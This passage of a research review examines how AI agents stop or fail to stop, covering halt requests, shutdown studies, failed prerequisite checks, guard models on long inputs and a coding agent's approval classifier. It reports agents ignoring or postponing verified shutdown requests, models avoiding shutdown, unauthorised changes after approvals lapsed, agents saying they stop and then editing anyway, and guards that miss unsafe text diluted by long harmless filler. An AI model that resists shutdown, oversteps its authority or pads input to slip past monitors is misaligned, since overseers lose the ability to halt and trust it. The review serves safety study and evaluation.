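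Other experiments suggest that one task can impair the next without draining a shared resource. People who had to ignore words did worse on a later memory test for words but not on one for arrows. People who had to ignore arrows did worse only on the arrow test. If ignoring words and ignoring arrows had drained the same resource, both groups should have done worse on both tests.

A person's motivation may fall instead. Behrens and colleagues describe two views of what cognitive fatigue is for. One is that it shifts people towards activities that are more rewarding or take less effort. The other is that it protects people by making them want to stop before the activity harms them. On either view, a tired person may still be able to perform well but be less willing to make the effort. If so, a reward should restore much of the lost performance.

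If lapses are the main problem, a tired person should stop normally on most trials and fail completely on a few. Rewards might help here too, because people who care more about the result may pay closer attention. A recovery after a reward would therefore not by itself rule out lapses.

A better test would give people the stop-signal task before and after a long drive. It would include very short stop-signal delays, which help to separate missed signals from slow cancellation. Offering a reward in some of the later blocks would show whether extra motivation reduces missed signals, slow cancellations or both.

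The table shows which step each condition seems to affect. The evidence is strongest for difficulty in applying a long or changing rule and weakest for a direct effect on cancellation.

| Condition | Noticing the signal | Keeping the rule in mind | Cancelling in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list of no-go items | No clear evidence of a problem | Harder to apply the list, even when people can recall it | Little sign of a general problem: errors under a fixed rule stayed about the same |
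| Second task that needs a response | Little sign of a problem with one fixed signal | Little sign of a problem with one fixed rule | Stopping time about the same as in a single task |
| Memory task alongside stopping | Missed signals may explain some apparent slowing | Other material may weaken the prepared rule | Mixed results: some experiments found longer stopping times |
| Stop rule that keeps changing | No separate measure | Harder, especially when people have to remember a description | Going and stopping interfere, so no valid estimate of stopping time |
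| 90 minutes of simulated driving | Probably more lapses | No separate measure | No increase in no-go errors, but slower go responses may hide a problem |
| One or two nights without sleep | Probably more lapses | No separate measure | More no-go errors, but the cause is uncertain |
| A few minutes of self-control | No direct measure | No direct measure | No direct measure; almost no effect on a later task that required ignoring misleading information |

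## When the acting model must stop itself: halt requests and failed checks

An agent without a veto component depends on the acting model to stop itself. A user may ask the model to halt partway through a job, or a result it has just calculated may show that the next action is invalid. In both cases, the model has to detect the request or result, infer that it should stop, and hold back the next tool call. The action log looks much the same whichever stage fails, because the work continues, but each failure needs a different remedy.

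### A halt request in the middle of a job

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam asked agents to check a server's health by looking up its disk use, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. Each agent could run only commands that read information. After its first or second command, it received a notice to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control to the operator. In 20 runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, as if the server had sent it. In another 20, it arrived as a message in the conversation.

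The 40 agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. None stopped after receiving the notice, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was nearly all of the remaining work. Where the notice appeared affected only whether they mentioned it. All 20 agents that received it as a message acknowledged it in their final answer, but none of the 20 that received it in command output did.

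An agent could have registered the halt request and left it out of its summary, so a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that it missed the request. Runs in which the agent reports the request are more informative because the agent has clearly registered it, whereas a person who fails to stop may have had a trigger failure.

Munirathinam counted any further command as a failure to stop, but some of the agents may have been winding down rather than ignoring the request. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for generating agent safety tests, uses a looser rule. After an interruption, an agent may still observe, save its progress and cancel queued work, but it fails if it acknowledges the signal and carries on with the operation. A few read-only commands might be acceptable under that rule. The health check is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would do while deleting files.

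The failure also depended on the model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acknowledged the notice in 19 of 20 runs and stopped in 16, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none.

Agents generally withdrew more often before starting than partway through. When a notice at login barred automated access, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. (A fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, usually did not reach the notice.) But the models most likely to withdraw at login were not the most likely to stop partway through. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs at login and never stopped partway through, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in only 11 of 20 at login but stopped in 16 of 20 partway through. The two notices were worded differently, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, an operator who tested only withdrawal at login would have chosen GPT-4o-mini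 over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is the wrong choice for a job that might need interrupting.

### Stopping the loop from outside

Munirathinam also built an interceptor, software that reads each tool result before the model does and ends the agent's loop if it finds a halt notice. In a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs. When the same models received the notice without the interceptor, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, so the other five models stopped in 8 of 100.

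The interceptor's perfect score follows from its design. Every halt notice begins with a fixed string, which the experimenter inserts and the software searches for. Once the software finds the string, the model gets no further turn. The 60 runs without a halt notice produced no false alarms because the string never appeared. These runs confirm that the software works with six real models, including when a model issues several tool calls at once. They cannot show how well an interceptor would recognise a harmful action that carries no label, which is what most veto components have to do. A fixed string is also easy to misuse, since anyone who can insert it into a tool result can halt the agent.

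*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to govern AI agents, explains why the software that runs a model's tool calls can stop the model when a request doesn't. Even a firm instruction to stop is only one of the inputs that affect what the model does next, but the software can always block the next tool call.

That control doesn't extend to work the agent has already handed off. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that one task can create queued jobs, scheduled jobs and permissions held by other services, all of which may outlive the original process. Even after a remote service acknowledges a cancellation, the job may finish before the cancellation takes effect.

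### Newer models and signed requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cut off recorded agent sessions at various points and inserted one of six shutdown requests. Some requests were plain instructions to stop, while others gave a reason, such as an emergency elsewhere or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the software to check that the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature.

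Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply with shutdown requests 0.8% of the time on a set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. These rates are far lower than those in the health check, but the test was also easier to pass because the instructions explained in advance how a shutdown request would work and gave the model a specific way to stop.

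In separate runs without a signature check, every model failed more often on the programming tasks, the command-line tasks or both. The failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. In 77% of the failures across both sets of tasks, the agent silently continued rather than refusing or postponing. The runs without a signature check also named no trusted operator, so the check may not account for the whole difference, although Biyani and colleagues emphasise its value.

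An agent needs some way to tell whether a request is genuine. The team also planted a shutdown request in files and database results that agents read while working, where an outsider might have put it. With no signature to check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests, Claude Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Gemini had also been among the models most likely to obey genuine requests, and Qwen among the least likely. Much of the difference between these models therefore looks like a difference in criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they stop. A signature can improve sensitivity by giving the model better evidence.

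Doubt about the source does not explain every failure, since 61% of failures in the developer sessions came after the software had confirmed the signature. In one programming task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because the model had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another trial, it treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. However, some failures may have been slips. In 18.5% of failures in the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

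The timing of the request had no consistent effect. On the programming tasks, failures rose from 0.3% near the beginning of a session to 1.2% near the end, partly because more agents wrote that they had almost finished. On the command-line tasks, failures peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. Failures hardly changed in the developer sessions. The results don't measure fatigue, because each model received the recorded history all at once, but they do suggest that having little work left can make some models less likely to stop.

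Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. These estimates averaged at least 0.95 for the programming and command-line tasks but 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The 1.4% failure rate in the developer sessions is therefore probably the best guide to ordinary work, at least where the agent has a signature check and a clear way to stop.

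### A failed check in the agent's own results

Sometimes an agent should stop because of a number it has just calculated, even though nobody has asked it to. *DMAIC-Bench*, by Peng, Cheng and colleagues, tests this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality projects, in which many analyses are valid only if an earlier check has passed.

In one task, inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. The agent must first check whether their judgements match an answer key, using a score called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The project requires at least 0.60 from every inspector. The inspectors fall short, the factory rewrites its criteria, and a second study tests the inspectors again. In one version of the data, the lowest score rises to 0.94, and the agent should go on to analyse the reject rate. In another, the lowest score reaches only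 0.55, which makes the reject counts unreliable, so the agent should end the analysis and recommend checking the boards with an instrument.

Given the second version, GPT-6-astra calculated the score correctly and wrote that the new criteria "did not validate measurement". In the same turn, it requested more production data. It then ran four analyses that depended on reliable inspection and described their results as provisional. On this task, all 13 models in the study calculated both agreement scores correctly and continued working.

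The full set of tasks contains 40 decision points with matched versions like these. The instructions and the position in the project are the same, and only the data determine whether the agent should proceed. Across the 13 models, agents chose correctly on 92% of go decisions and 19% of no-go decisions. Some no-go decisions required a different analysis rather than an end to the project, and agents followed the correct alternative from start to finish in only 6 of 234 attempts.

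A general tendency to press on does not explain every error, because at two decision points agents often went back and repeated earlier work after a test had confirmed that an improvement had worked. Perhaps the models tend to run every analysis that seems relevant, even when an earlier result has ruled it out. The instructions may encourage this. In the circuit-board task, they require the agent to report whether the reject rate has held steady and how it compares with the required level. They also require it to admit when it can't compute something, but an agent that runs the forbidden analysis is still partly doing what the user asked.

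A simple veto component would have prevented few of these errors. In 40 of the 49 tasks that required stopping or a detour, the software did not withhold the data for the forbidden analysis. In many cases, the failed check and the forbidden analysis used the same data, so a component that controlled access to data could not have blocked the analysis while allowing the check. To do that, it would have had to inspect the code the agent was about to run and track which check had failed.

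### Late stops

*DMAIC-Bench* counts a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent discards the result. To see how often these errors affected the conclusions, certified quality experts reviewed 60 decisions from 11 of the models without knowing which model had made them. In this sample, automatic scoring gave 90% accuracy on go decisions and 17% on no-go decisions, a gap of 73 percentage points. The experts, who judged the written reports, scored them at 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points.

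In 32 of the sampled no-go decisions, the agent had taken the wrong route. In 17 of these, the report stated a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action the evidence had ruled out. In the other 15, it omitted the invalid result or used an alternative the experts accepted. After weighting the sample to represent all no-go decisions, Peng and colleagues estimated that reports relied on invalid evidence 47% of the time, with a plausible range of 31% to 61%.

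Many agents therefore stopped late, after doing the forbidden calculation but before drawing the forbidden conclusion. A late stop can be good enough when the agent only produces a report, because an unused calculation does little harm. It would not help an agent whose next step was to delete a database.

### Permission, rules and reminders

An agent may carry on because it expects an unfinished task to count as a failure. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding a paragraph to the instructions. It explained that a project that ends at a failed prerequisite is complete and that continuing earns nothing. This greatly improved GPT-6-astra's no-go accuracy but somewhat lowered its go accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on no-go decisions and stayed at 81% on go decisions. But 12 of the 13 models remained below 50% on no-go decisions, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did not improve.

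The team then compared five sets of instructions in 960 more runs with GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek-v4-pro, the models that permission had helped most and least.

| Instructions | GPT-6-astra, no-go | GPT-6-astra, go | DeepSeek-v4-pro, no-go | DeepSeek-v4-pro, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Same permission, reworded | 70% | 73% | 28% | 82% |
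| Rule against invalid analyses | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| Rule plus automatic reminders | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

Permission helped GPT-6-astra far more than the rule did. The rule halved the model's accuracy on go decisions, and the small gain on no-go decisions could be chance. DeepSeek-v4-pro responded little to permission but clearly improved under the rule. No instruction worked well for both models, so an operator would have to test each model on both kinds of decision.

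The reminders are the closest of these conditions to an explicit check before acting. The agent reported each value it calculated, and the software indicated whether the prerequisite held. DeepSeek-v4-pro used this system in all 96 runs, and the software reported a failed prerequisite in 67 of them. Its no-go accuracy was still only 49%, and the gain over the rule alone was small enough to be due to chance.

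Models can do much better when the instructions are explicit. Peng and colleagues also wrote 16 genetics tasks whose instructions stated the checks and the consequences of failing them. Three OpenAI models made the right choice on 62 of 72 no-go decisions. When the team removed the consequences and left only the thresholds, correct first attempts fell from 20 of 24 to 17 of 24. The genetics tasks differed from the industrial ones in several other ways, so the wording may explain only part of the higher accuracy.

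Wording matters for halt requests too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and the chance to avoid a shutdown that would interrupt their work. When told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 avoided it in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over all others.

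### Noticing, inferring and acting

The 13 models in *DMAIC-Bench* made 548 errors on no-go decisions in their first attempts. Peng and colleagues sorted these errors by what the agent had calculated at the decision point.

| Result of the check | Errors |
|---|---|
| Agent reported the failing value correctly | 201 |
| Agent reported a wrong value | 111 |
| Agent reported a value that pointed to the other route | 101 |
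| Agent did not run the check | 82 |
| Agent did not report the value | 51 |
| Scorer could not verify the value | 2 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the agent went wrong before it had correct evidence that it should stop, so better restraint alone would not have helped. By contrast, in 174 of the 201 errors in the first row, the agent recorded the failing result before it ran the forbidden analysis. Agents stopped correctly in 71 other cases where they had reported a verified failing value, so they heeded a correct result about one time in four (71 of 272).

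Even those 174 errors may not all be failures to act, because a model can record a correct number without inferring what it rules out. GPT-6-astra clearly made that inference in the circuit-board task, because it wrote that the inspection method had failed. The instruction experiment is consistent with both explanations, a missed inference and a failure to act on it. DeepSeek-v4-pro improved when it received the rule, which would help a model that had not been making the inference. GPT-6-astra improved when it received permission, which would help a model that had made the inference but still treated finishing the task as required. Two models are too few to establish this, but comparing the effects of the two instructions could help diagnose a new model.

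Failures to notice a reason to stop are easier to isolate. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave agents 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a customer's ticket. The instructions allowed the change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, the approval lapsed or one of those conditions changed. In some runs, the agent received no signal that this had happened. In others, a notice came with the result of its latest tool call, or the agent had a tool for checking the current status.

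Without a signal, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With the notice, the counts fell to one and zero. Both models could infer that they should stop, and did so, when the information reached them. They also responded to a notice in tool output, where the older OpenAI models that Munirathinam tested had never acknowledged one. Clear instructions may also have helped, since Santos-Grueiro told the agents in advance what a lost approval meant.

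A status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised changes fell to two. Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12 runs and still made 22 unauthorised changes. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, made 15 despite the notice. In 12 of those runs, it had issued the final call together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive, so these failures resemble responses that have passed the point of no return when the stop signal comes.

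A test that scores only an agent's stated decision to stop would miss cases where the agent then carries on, so a tester has to compare the agent's words with its actions. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) proposes such a measure for coding agents, the "stop-then-edit discrepancy", which uses the transcript and the changed files to detect an agent that says it is stopping and then edits the code anyway. The paper also suggests rewarding agents during training for stopping at the right time.

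### Checking the rules inside the agent

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that the acting model should check its own actions, much as people use executive function to restrain themselves. Executive function is the set of mental abilities people use to hold a rule in mind, suppress an impulse and adapt to new circumstances. They compare the language model to the brain, the text it can currently read to working memory, and a check against the rules to inhibitory control.

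Before each important action, the agent states what it intends to do, reviews the relevant rules and reasons about whether they permit the action. It then decides to proceed, revise the action or refer it to a person, and records its reasoning. Four layers of rules cover the whole organisation, one workflow, one agent and temporary situations such as an emergency. Software selects the rules that apply and places them in the agent's prompt.

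Bandara and colleagues tried this on a system that manages supermarket supplies. One rule required human approval for orders over $10,000, so an agent that wanted to place a $45,000 order was supposed to refer it to a manager. Across four such scenarios, run ten times each, 38 of the 40 decisions were correct. The check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

Both errors were misses. In each, the agent found the right rules and recognised the conflict, then reasoned its way to a conclusion that broke them. Only 30 of the 40 runs required the agent to do something other than proceed, so the miss rate was 2 in 30, or about 7%. Bandara and colleagues emphasise that every referral to a person was justified, but that figure measures false alarms and would not count a large order that the agent should have referred but didn't.

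They also claim that rules built into an agent's reasoning produce more consistent behaviour than external enforcement. They base this partly on research in which people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them. But they acknowledge that a language model does not internalise rules in this sense, since it reads them again each time. They did not run the same scenarios with an external check, so their results cannot show which approach is better.

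The proposal is most promising for failures to infer. An agent that is given the right rule and must reason about it should overlook fewer prohibitions, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did improve when its instructions stated the rule. The evidence on failures to act is less encouraging. GPT-6-astra wrote the correct diagnosis but continued anyway, and DeepSeek-v4-pro often continued after receiving a software message that a prerequisite had failed. Bandara and colleagues themselves cite studies of people with prefrontal damage who can state a rule but fail to follow it.

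In Bandara and colleagues' design, the same model reasons about the rule, gives the verdict and is supposed to obey it. A developer could change the last step so that the software runs the tool only if the verdict is to proceed. This would make the model's own judgement a blocking check, so the model could not decide to stop and then act anyway. It would not have caught the two errors in the supermarket test, because the verdicts themselves were wrong. For applications that need certainty, Bandara and colleagues recommend a fixed, rule-based layer outside the model as a backup.

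## Guard models reading long inputs

Fixed rules can block only the text they describe, so developers often add a guard model to catch other harmful text. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a piece of text and labels it safe or unsafe. Most guards are fairly small language models with extra training on examples of harmful requests and replies. A guard acts as a veto component when software withholds any text the guard labels unsafe.

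Developers train and test guard models mostly on short text. In an agent, a guard may have to read whole documents, program files and hours of tool results, so its input can be far longer than anything it saw in training.

### A short unsafe passage in a long harmless text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took safe and unsafe passages from 17 existing test sets and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia text to make inputs of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. A guard passed if its label for the whole input matched the passage's label. They tested 13 guards in 15 configurations, because two guards have both a strict and a loose setting.

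From the shortest inputs to the longest, the guards' average recall of unsafe items (the share they labelled unsafe) fell by 50 percentage points, while their average recall of safe items changed by only about one point. The table shows how much individual guards differed.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 words |
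|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 69% | 81% | 80% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 50% | 67% | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 33% | 85% | 95% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 15% | 92% | 98% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 0% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 0.1% | 84% | 57% | 39.7% |

The last column shows outputs that the software could not interpret as a verdict. Four guards produced these on 6.5% to 39.7% of the longest inputs. Chen and colleagues scored every unreadable output as wrong, so it counted as a false alarm if the passage was safe and a miss if it was unsafe. In a working agent, the result would depend on whether the system is fail-open or fail-closed.

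These failures also hide a trend in the averages. Safe recall fell in the four guards with many unreadable outputs, but it rose by about 8 points on average in the other 11 configurations, which had become less likely to label anything unsafe. For LlamaGuard3, the rates imply that the criterion rose from about 0.5 to 1.6, while d' fell from about 1.8 to just over 1. A lower threshold would therefore recover only part of the loss. Returning the criterion to 0.5 on the longest inputs would raise unsafe recall from 15% to about 51%, but it would also raise false alarms from 2% to about 15%.

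### Dilution or length?

Adding harmless text makes an input longer and makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made another set of inputs by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled the required length. Recall fell from 85% to 68% on these inputs, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. The team concluded that the unsafe passage's smaller share of the input causes most of the drop in recall.

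The control repeats the passage, which gives a guard many more chances to detect it, so the 18-point drop may understate the effect of length alone. Position also matters. In user requests of 16,384 words, guards caught passages at either end about 31 points more often than passages further in, even though the passage made up the same share of the text wherever it appeared.

Recall also fell when the filler was ordinary chat or program code instead of Wikipedia text. Six of the guards lost 41 points with chat and 35 with code, which is closer to what a coding agent reads.

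### From attention to verdict

A language model combines information from different parts of a text through components called attention heads. Each head distributes a fixed total weight across the input, so thousands of harmless words leave less weight for an unsafe passage, even if each word receives very little.

Chen and colleagues measured these weights in six guards at the point where the guard produces its verdict. On the longest inputs, the unsafe passage's share of attention was between a fifth and a third of what it was on the shortest. They then compared each guard's scores for the words "unsafe" and "safe", or their equivalents. The guard answers "unsafe" when that word scores higher. As inputs grew longer, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six guards, and in several of them "safe" often scored higher. When the unsafe passage filled the whole input, its share of attention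 rose with length and most guards' scores held steady.

After the team controlled for input length, attention still correlated with the score difference (0.65), and the score difference with recall (0.83). These figures come from only 48 averages (six guards at eight lengths), and Chen and colleagues say they are consistent with a causal chain but do not prove one.

Two interventions give better evidence. On inputs of about 8,000 words or more, hiding the filler from the guard raised recall from 48% to 70%. Hiding the unsafe passage instead, and showing an equally small amount of filler, lowered recall to 24%. Shortening the input therefore helped only if the unsafe passage remained. Recall is also an imperfect measure of whether guards detect that passage, since they apparently labelled many inputs unsafe without seeing it.

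In the other intervention, the team selected the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to unsafe passages than to filler, and multiplied their attention to the passage by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads clearly contribute to the verdict, but the gain is small compared with a 50-point loss, so much of the mechanism must lie elsewhere.

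### Why this is not human load

People also make more errors under load, but in the experiments on human stopping, the load was a second task or more rules to remember. The guards had one task and an unchanging set of rules. The filler didn't require a response or have to be remembered, and only reduced the share of the input that mattered to the verdict. The resemblance is therefore very loose, since missed stops increase with the amount of material in both cases but for different reasons.

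The rise in the criterion resembles people's reluctance to report rare targets, but a guard that classifies each input separately cannot learn this reluctance from earlier inputs or tire during a long session. A session weakens the guard in this way only if the text it reads keeps growing, so an engineer can avoid much of the problem by trimming that text.

### Averages, maximums and pieces

Dilution is easiest to see in a detector that combines evidence by a simple formula. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a request. A basic probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score, and there are two obvious ways to turn n scores into one:

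$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad\qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_{j}\, s_j$$

Harmless tokens lower the mean of a probe's token scores but cannot lower the maximum. The team trained its probes on short requests, then tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, some short and some embedded in very long computer code. A probe that used the mean missed 14% of the short requests and 99% of the long ones. One that learned how much weight to give each token missed 10% and 88%. One that took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest missed 9% of the short requests and 3% of the long ones.

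Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token gives harmless text another chance to score high. The ten-token version raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless inputs, but another probe based on maximums did on 82%. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training cost 22 times as much.

Checking text in pieces applies the same idea to an existing guard. Chen and colleagues split each input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each piece, and labelled the whole input unsafe if the guard flagged any of them. In their full method, the guard reads the whole input first. If it answers "safe", the software can run it again on pieces whose size depends on the input's length.

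Across six guards and all lengths, false alarms rose from 17% to 29%. Judging from the published scores, unsafe recall rose from roughly 53% to 84%, which would take d' from about 1.0 to 1.5. The method therefore made the guards better at telling safe from unsafe text, as well as stricter. Averaged over five test sets, the scores of two Nvidia guards rose by about 40 points, while PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, did not improve. The guards processed 1.4 times as much text for the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as much for the longest.

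Small pieces make false alarms much more common. With 64-word pieces, the false-alarm rate rose from 22% for inputs of four pieces to 75% for inputs of 512. If errors on different pieces are independent, one false alarm in about 440 added pieces would produce that increase. The rate might be higher on real documents, because Chen and colleagues had removed any filler that a set of guards flagged as unsafe.

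Even at the 29% rate, fewer than 3% of the guard's blocks would be correct if 1% of inputs were unsafe.

A boundary between pieces can also cut an unsafe passage in two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that reads overlapping windows, so that text near the edge of one window also appears in the next. More overlap gives better coverage but takes more compute.

### Long agent transcripts

Checking an input in pieces works only if the harm is visible within one piece. An agent might copy customer records into a folder and, fifty steps later, make that folder public. Either step could be acceptable alone. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of evidence compositional. They add that evidence in agent transcripts can also be sparse, with a few telling steps among many harmless ones, or delayed, with a long gap between an early clue and its consequence.

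Hong and colleagues' system condenses the whole transcript into a small set of learned numerical vectors, then uses them to guide its judgment of the original transcript. As the context in one test grew to more than 8,000 words, the system's safety score fell only from 79% to 76%. The score of a rival system that updated a fixed-size memory at each step fell from 78% to 55%. Hong and colleagues argue that the rival has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. A veto component faces a similar difficulty because it has to judge each action before the later steps happen.

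Guards also struggle with agents for reasons other than length. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,000 synthetic agent transcripts, averaging nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. LlamaGuard3 caught only 3.8% of the unsafe transcripts, compared with 26% of unsafe passages in Chen and colleagues' inputs of about 4,000 words. It had learned to recognise harmful content, but many of these transcripts contained harmful actions, such as using a tool without permission.

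AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent transcripts, caught 89% of unsafe transcripts, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 60% of the safe ones. Its d' was therefore only about 0.95, compared with roughly 0.7 for LlamaGuard3, whose figure is uncertain because it rests on about three false alarms. Most of the gap in recall between the two comes from AgentDoG's much lower criterion for flagging a transcript.

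*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading recall can be without the false-alarm rate. A language model judged a simulated support agent from only the customer's request and the final reply. It appeared to catch 34% to 76% of four kinds of fault. But none of the faults changed the reply, so the judge saw the same input with or without them and flagged the same share of correct runs. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. The simulated support desk was simple and scripted, but the result suggests that a guard may need a better procedure more than a shorter input.

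Some models handle long inputs well. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short harmful requests and 6% of long ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 11% and 55%. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked seven models whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data in synthetic agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When given a second run and a rule for comparing the two, five models held steady or improved as the sessions grew longer, while two became less accurate, by up to 39 points. Without the second run, the models were guessing at every length, because the leaked value looked as plausible as the correct one. Shortening the transcript or splitting it into pieces would not fix this, because the models would still lack the evidence they need.

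Evidence from longer transcripts is harder to interpret. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that existing methods located the decisive error in 35% to 50% of short agent transcripts but in fewer than 15% of long ones. These errors were task failures rather than safety violations, and a longer transcript also contains more steps that a method could wrongly pick. A model that classifies whole transcripts well may still misjudge the next action, which is what a veto component has to judge. *StepGuard* (2026) found that AgentDoG was better than the general model it came from at classifying whole transcripts but worse at classifying single steps.

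Real agent work can also be far longer than the inputs in any of these tests. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one evaluation of AI research skills in which a group of agents produced almost 13 million tokens, hundreds of times the length of the longest inputs in *LongGuard*.

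## Approval checks in coding agents

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are agents that write and run software on a developer's computer. Both used to rely on the developer to approve risky actions. In 2026 each company added a mode in which a second model makes that decision as a blocking check. The mode is called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

### Approval fatigue

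Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

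*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run any program.

Users can still be critical when a question seems worth their attention. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts.

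### What reaches auto mode's classifier

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. It sorts proposed actions into three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check, and so do commands that match a user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the check, because the developer can review and reverse them with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and the launch of subagents, which take on part of the work.

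The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions include more than twenty rules for blocking actions, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and bypassing review. The instructions also list exceptions and explain how to judge what the user has authorised.

Before each check, software removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, so the classifier reads only the user's messages and the calls themselves. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot argue for approval, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes tool results because they are the main way an outsider's instructions could enter. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier never reads the page, but it can still block the call because the user didn't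 ask for it.

This has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. The first explanation fits the dilution that Chen and colleagues found in guard models. When the classifier read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

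Subagents make it harder to judge whether the user has consented to a task. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so a task that no person requested would look fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks its work and can attach a warning to the results, but does not withhold them.

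### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

The classifier's first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the token is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model processes the same input again and reasons in writing before making the final decision. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower reasoning adds little time or computation overall.

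Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside and on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted. The last two rows of the table are derived from the misses on overeager actions and the false alarms.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
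|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |
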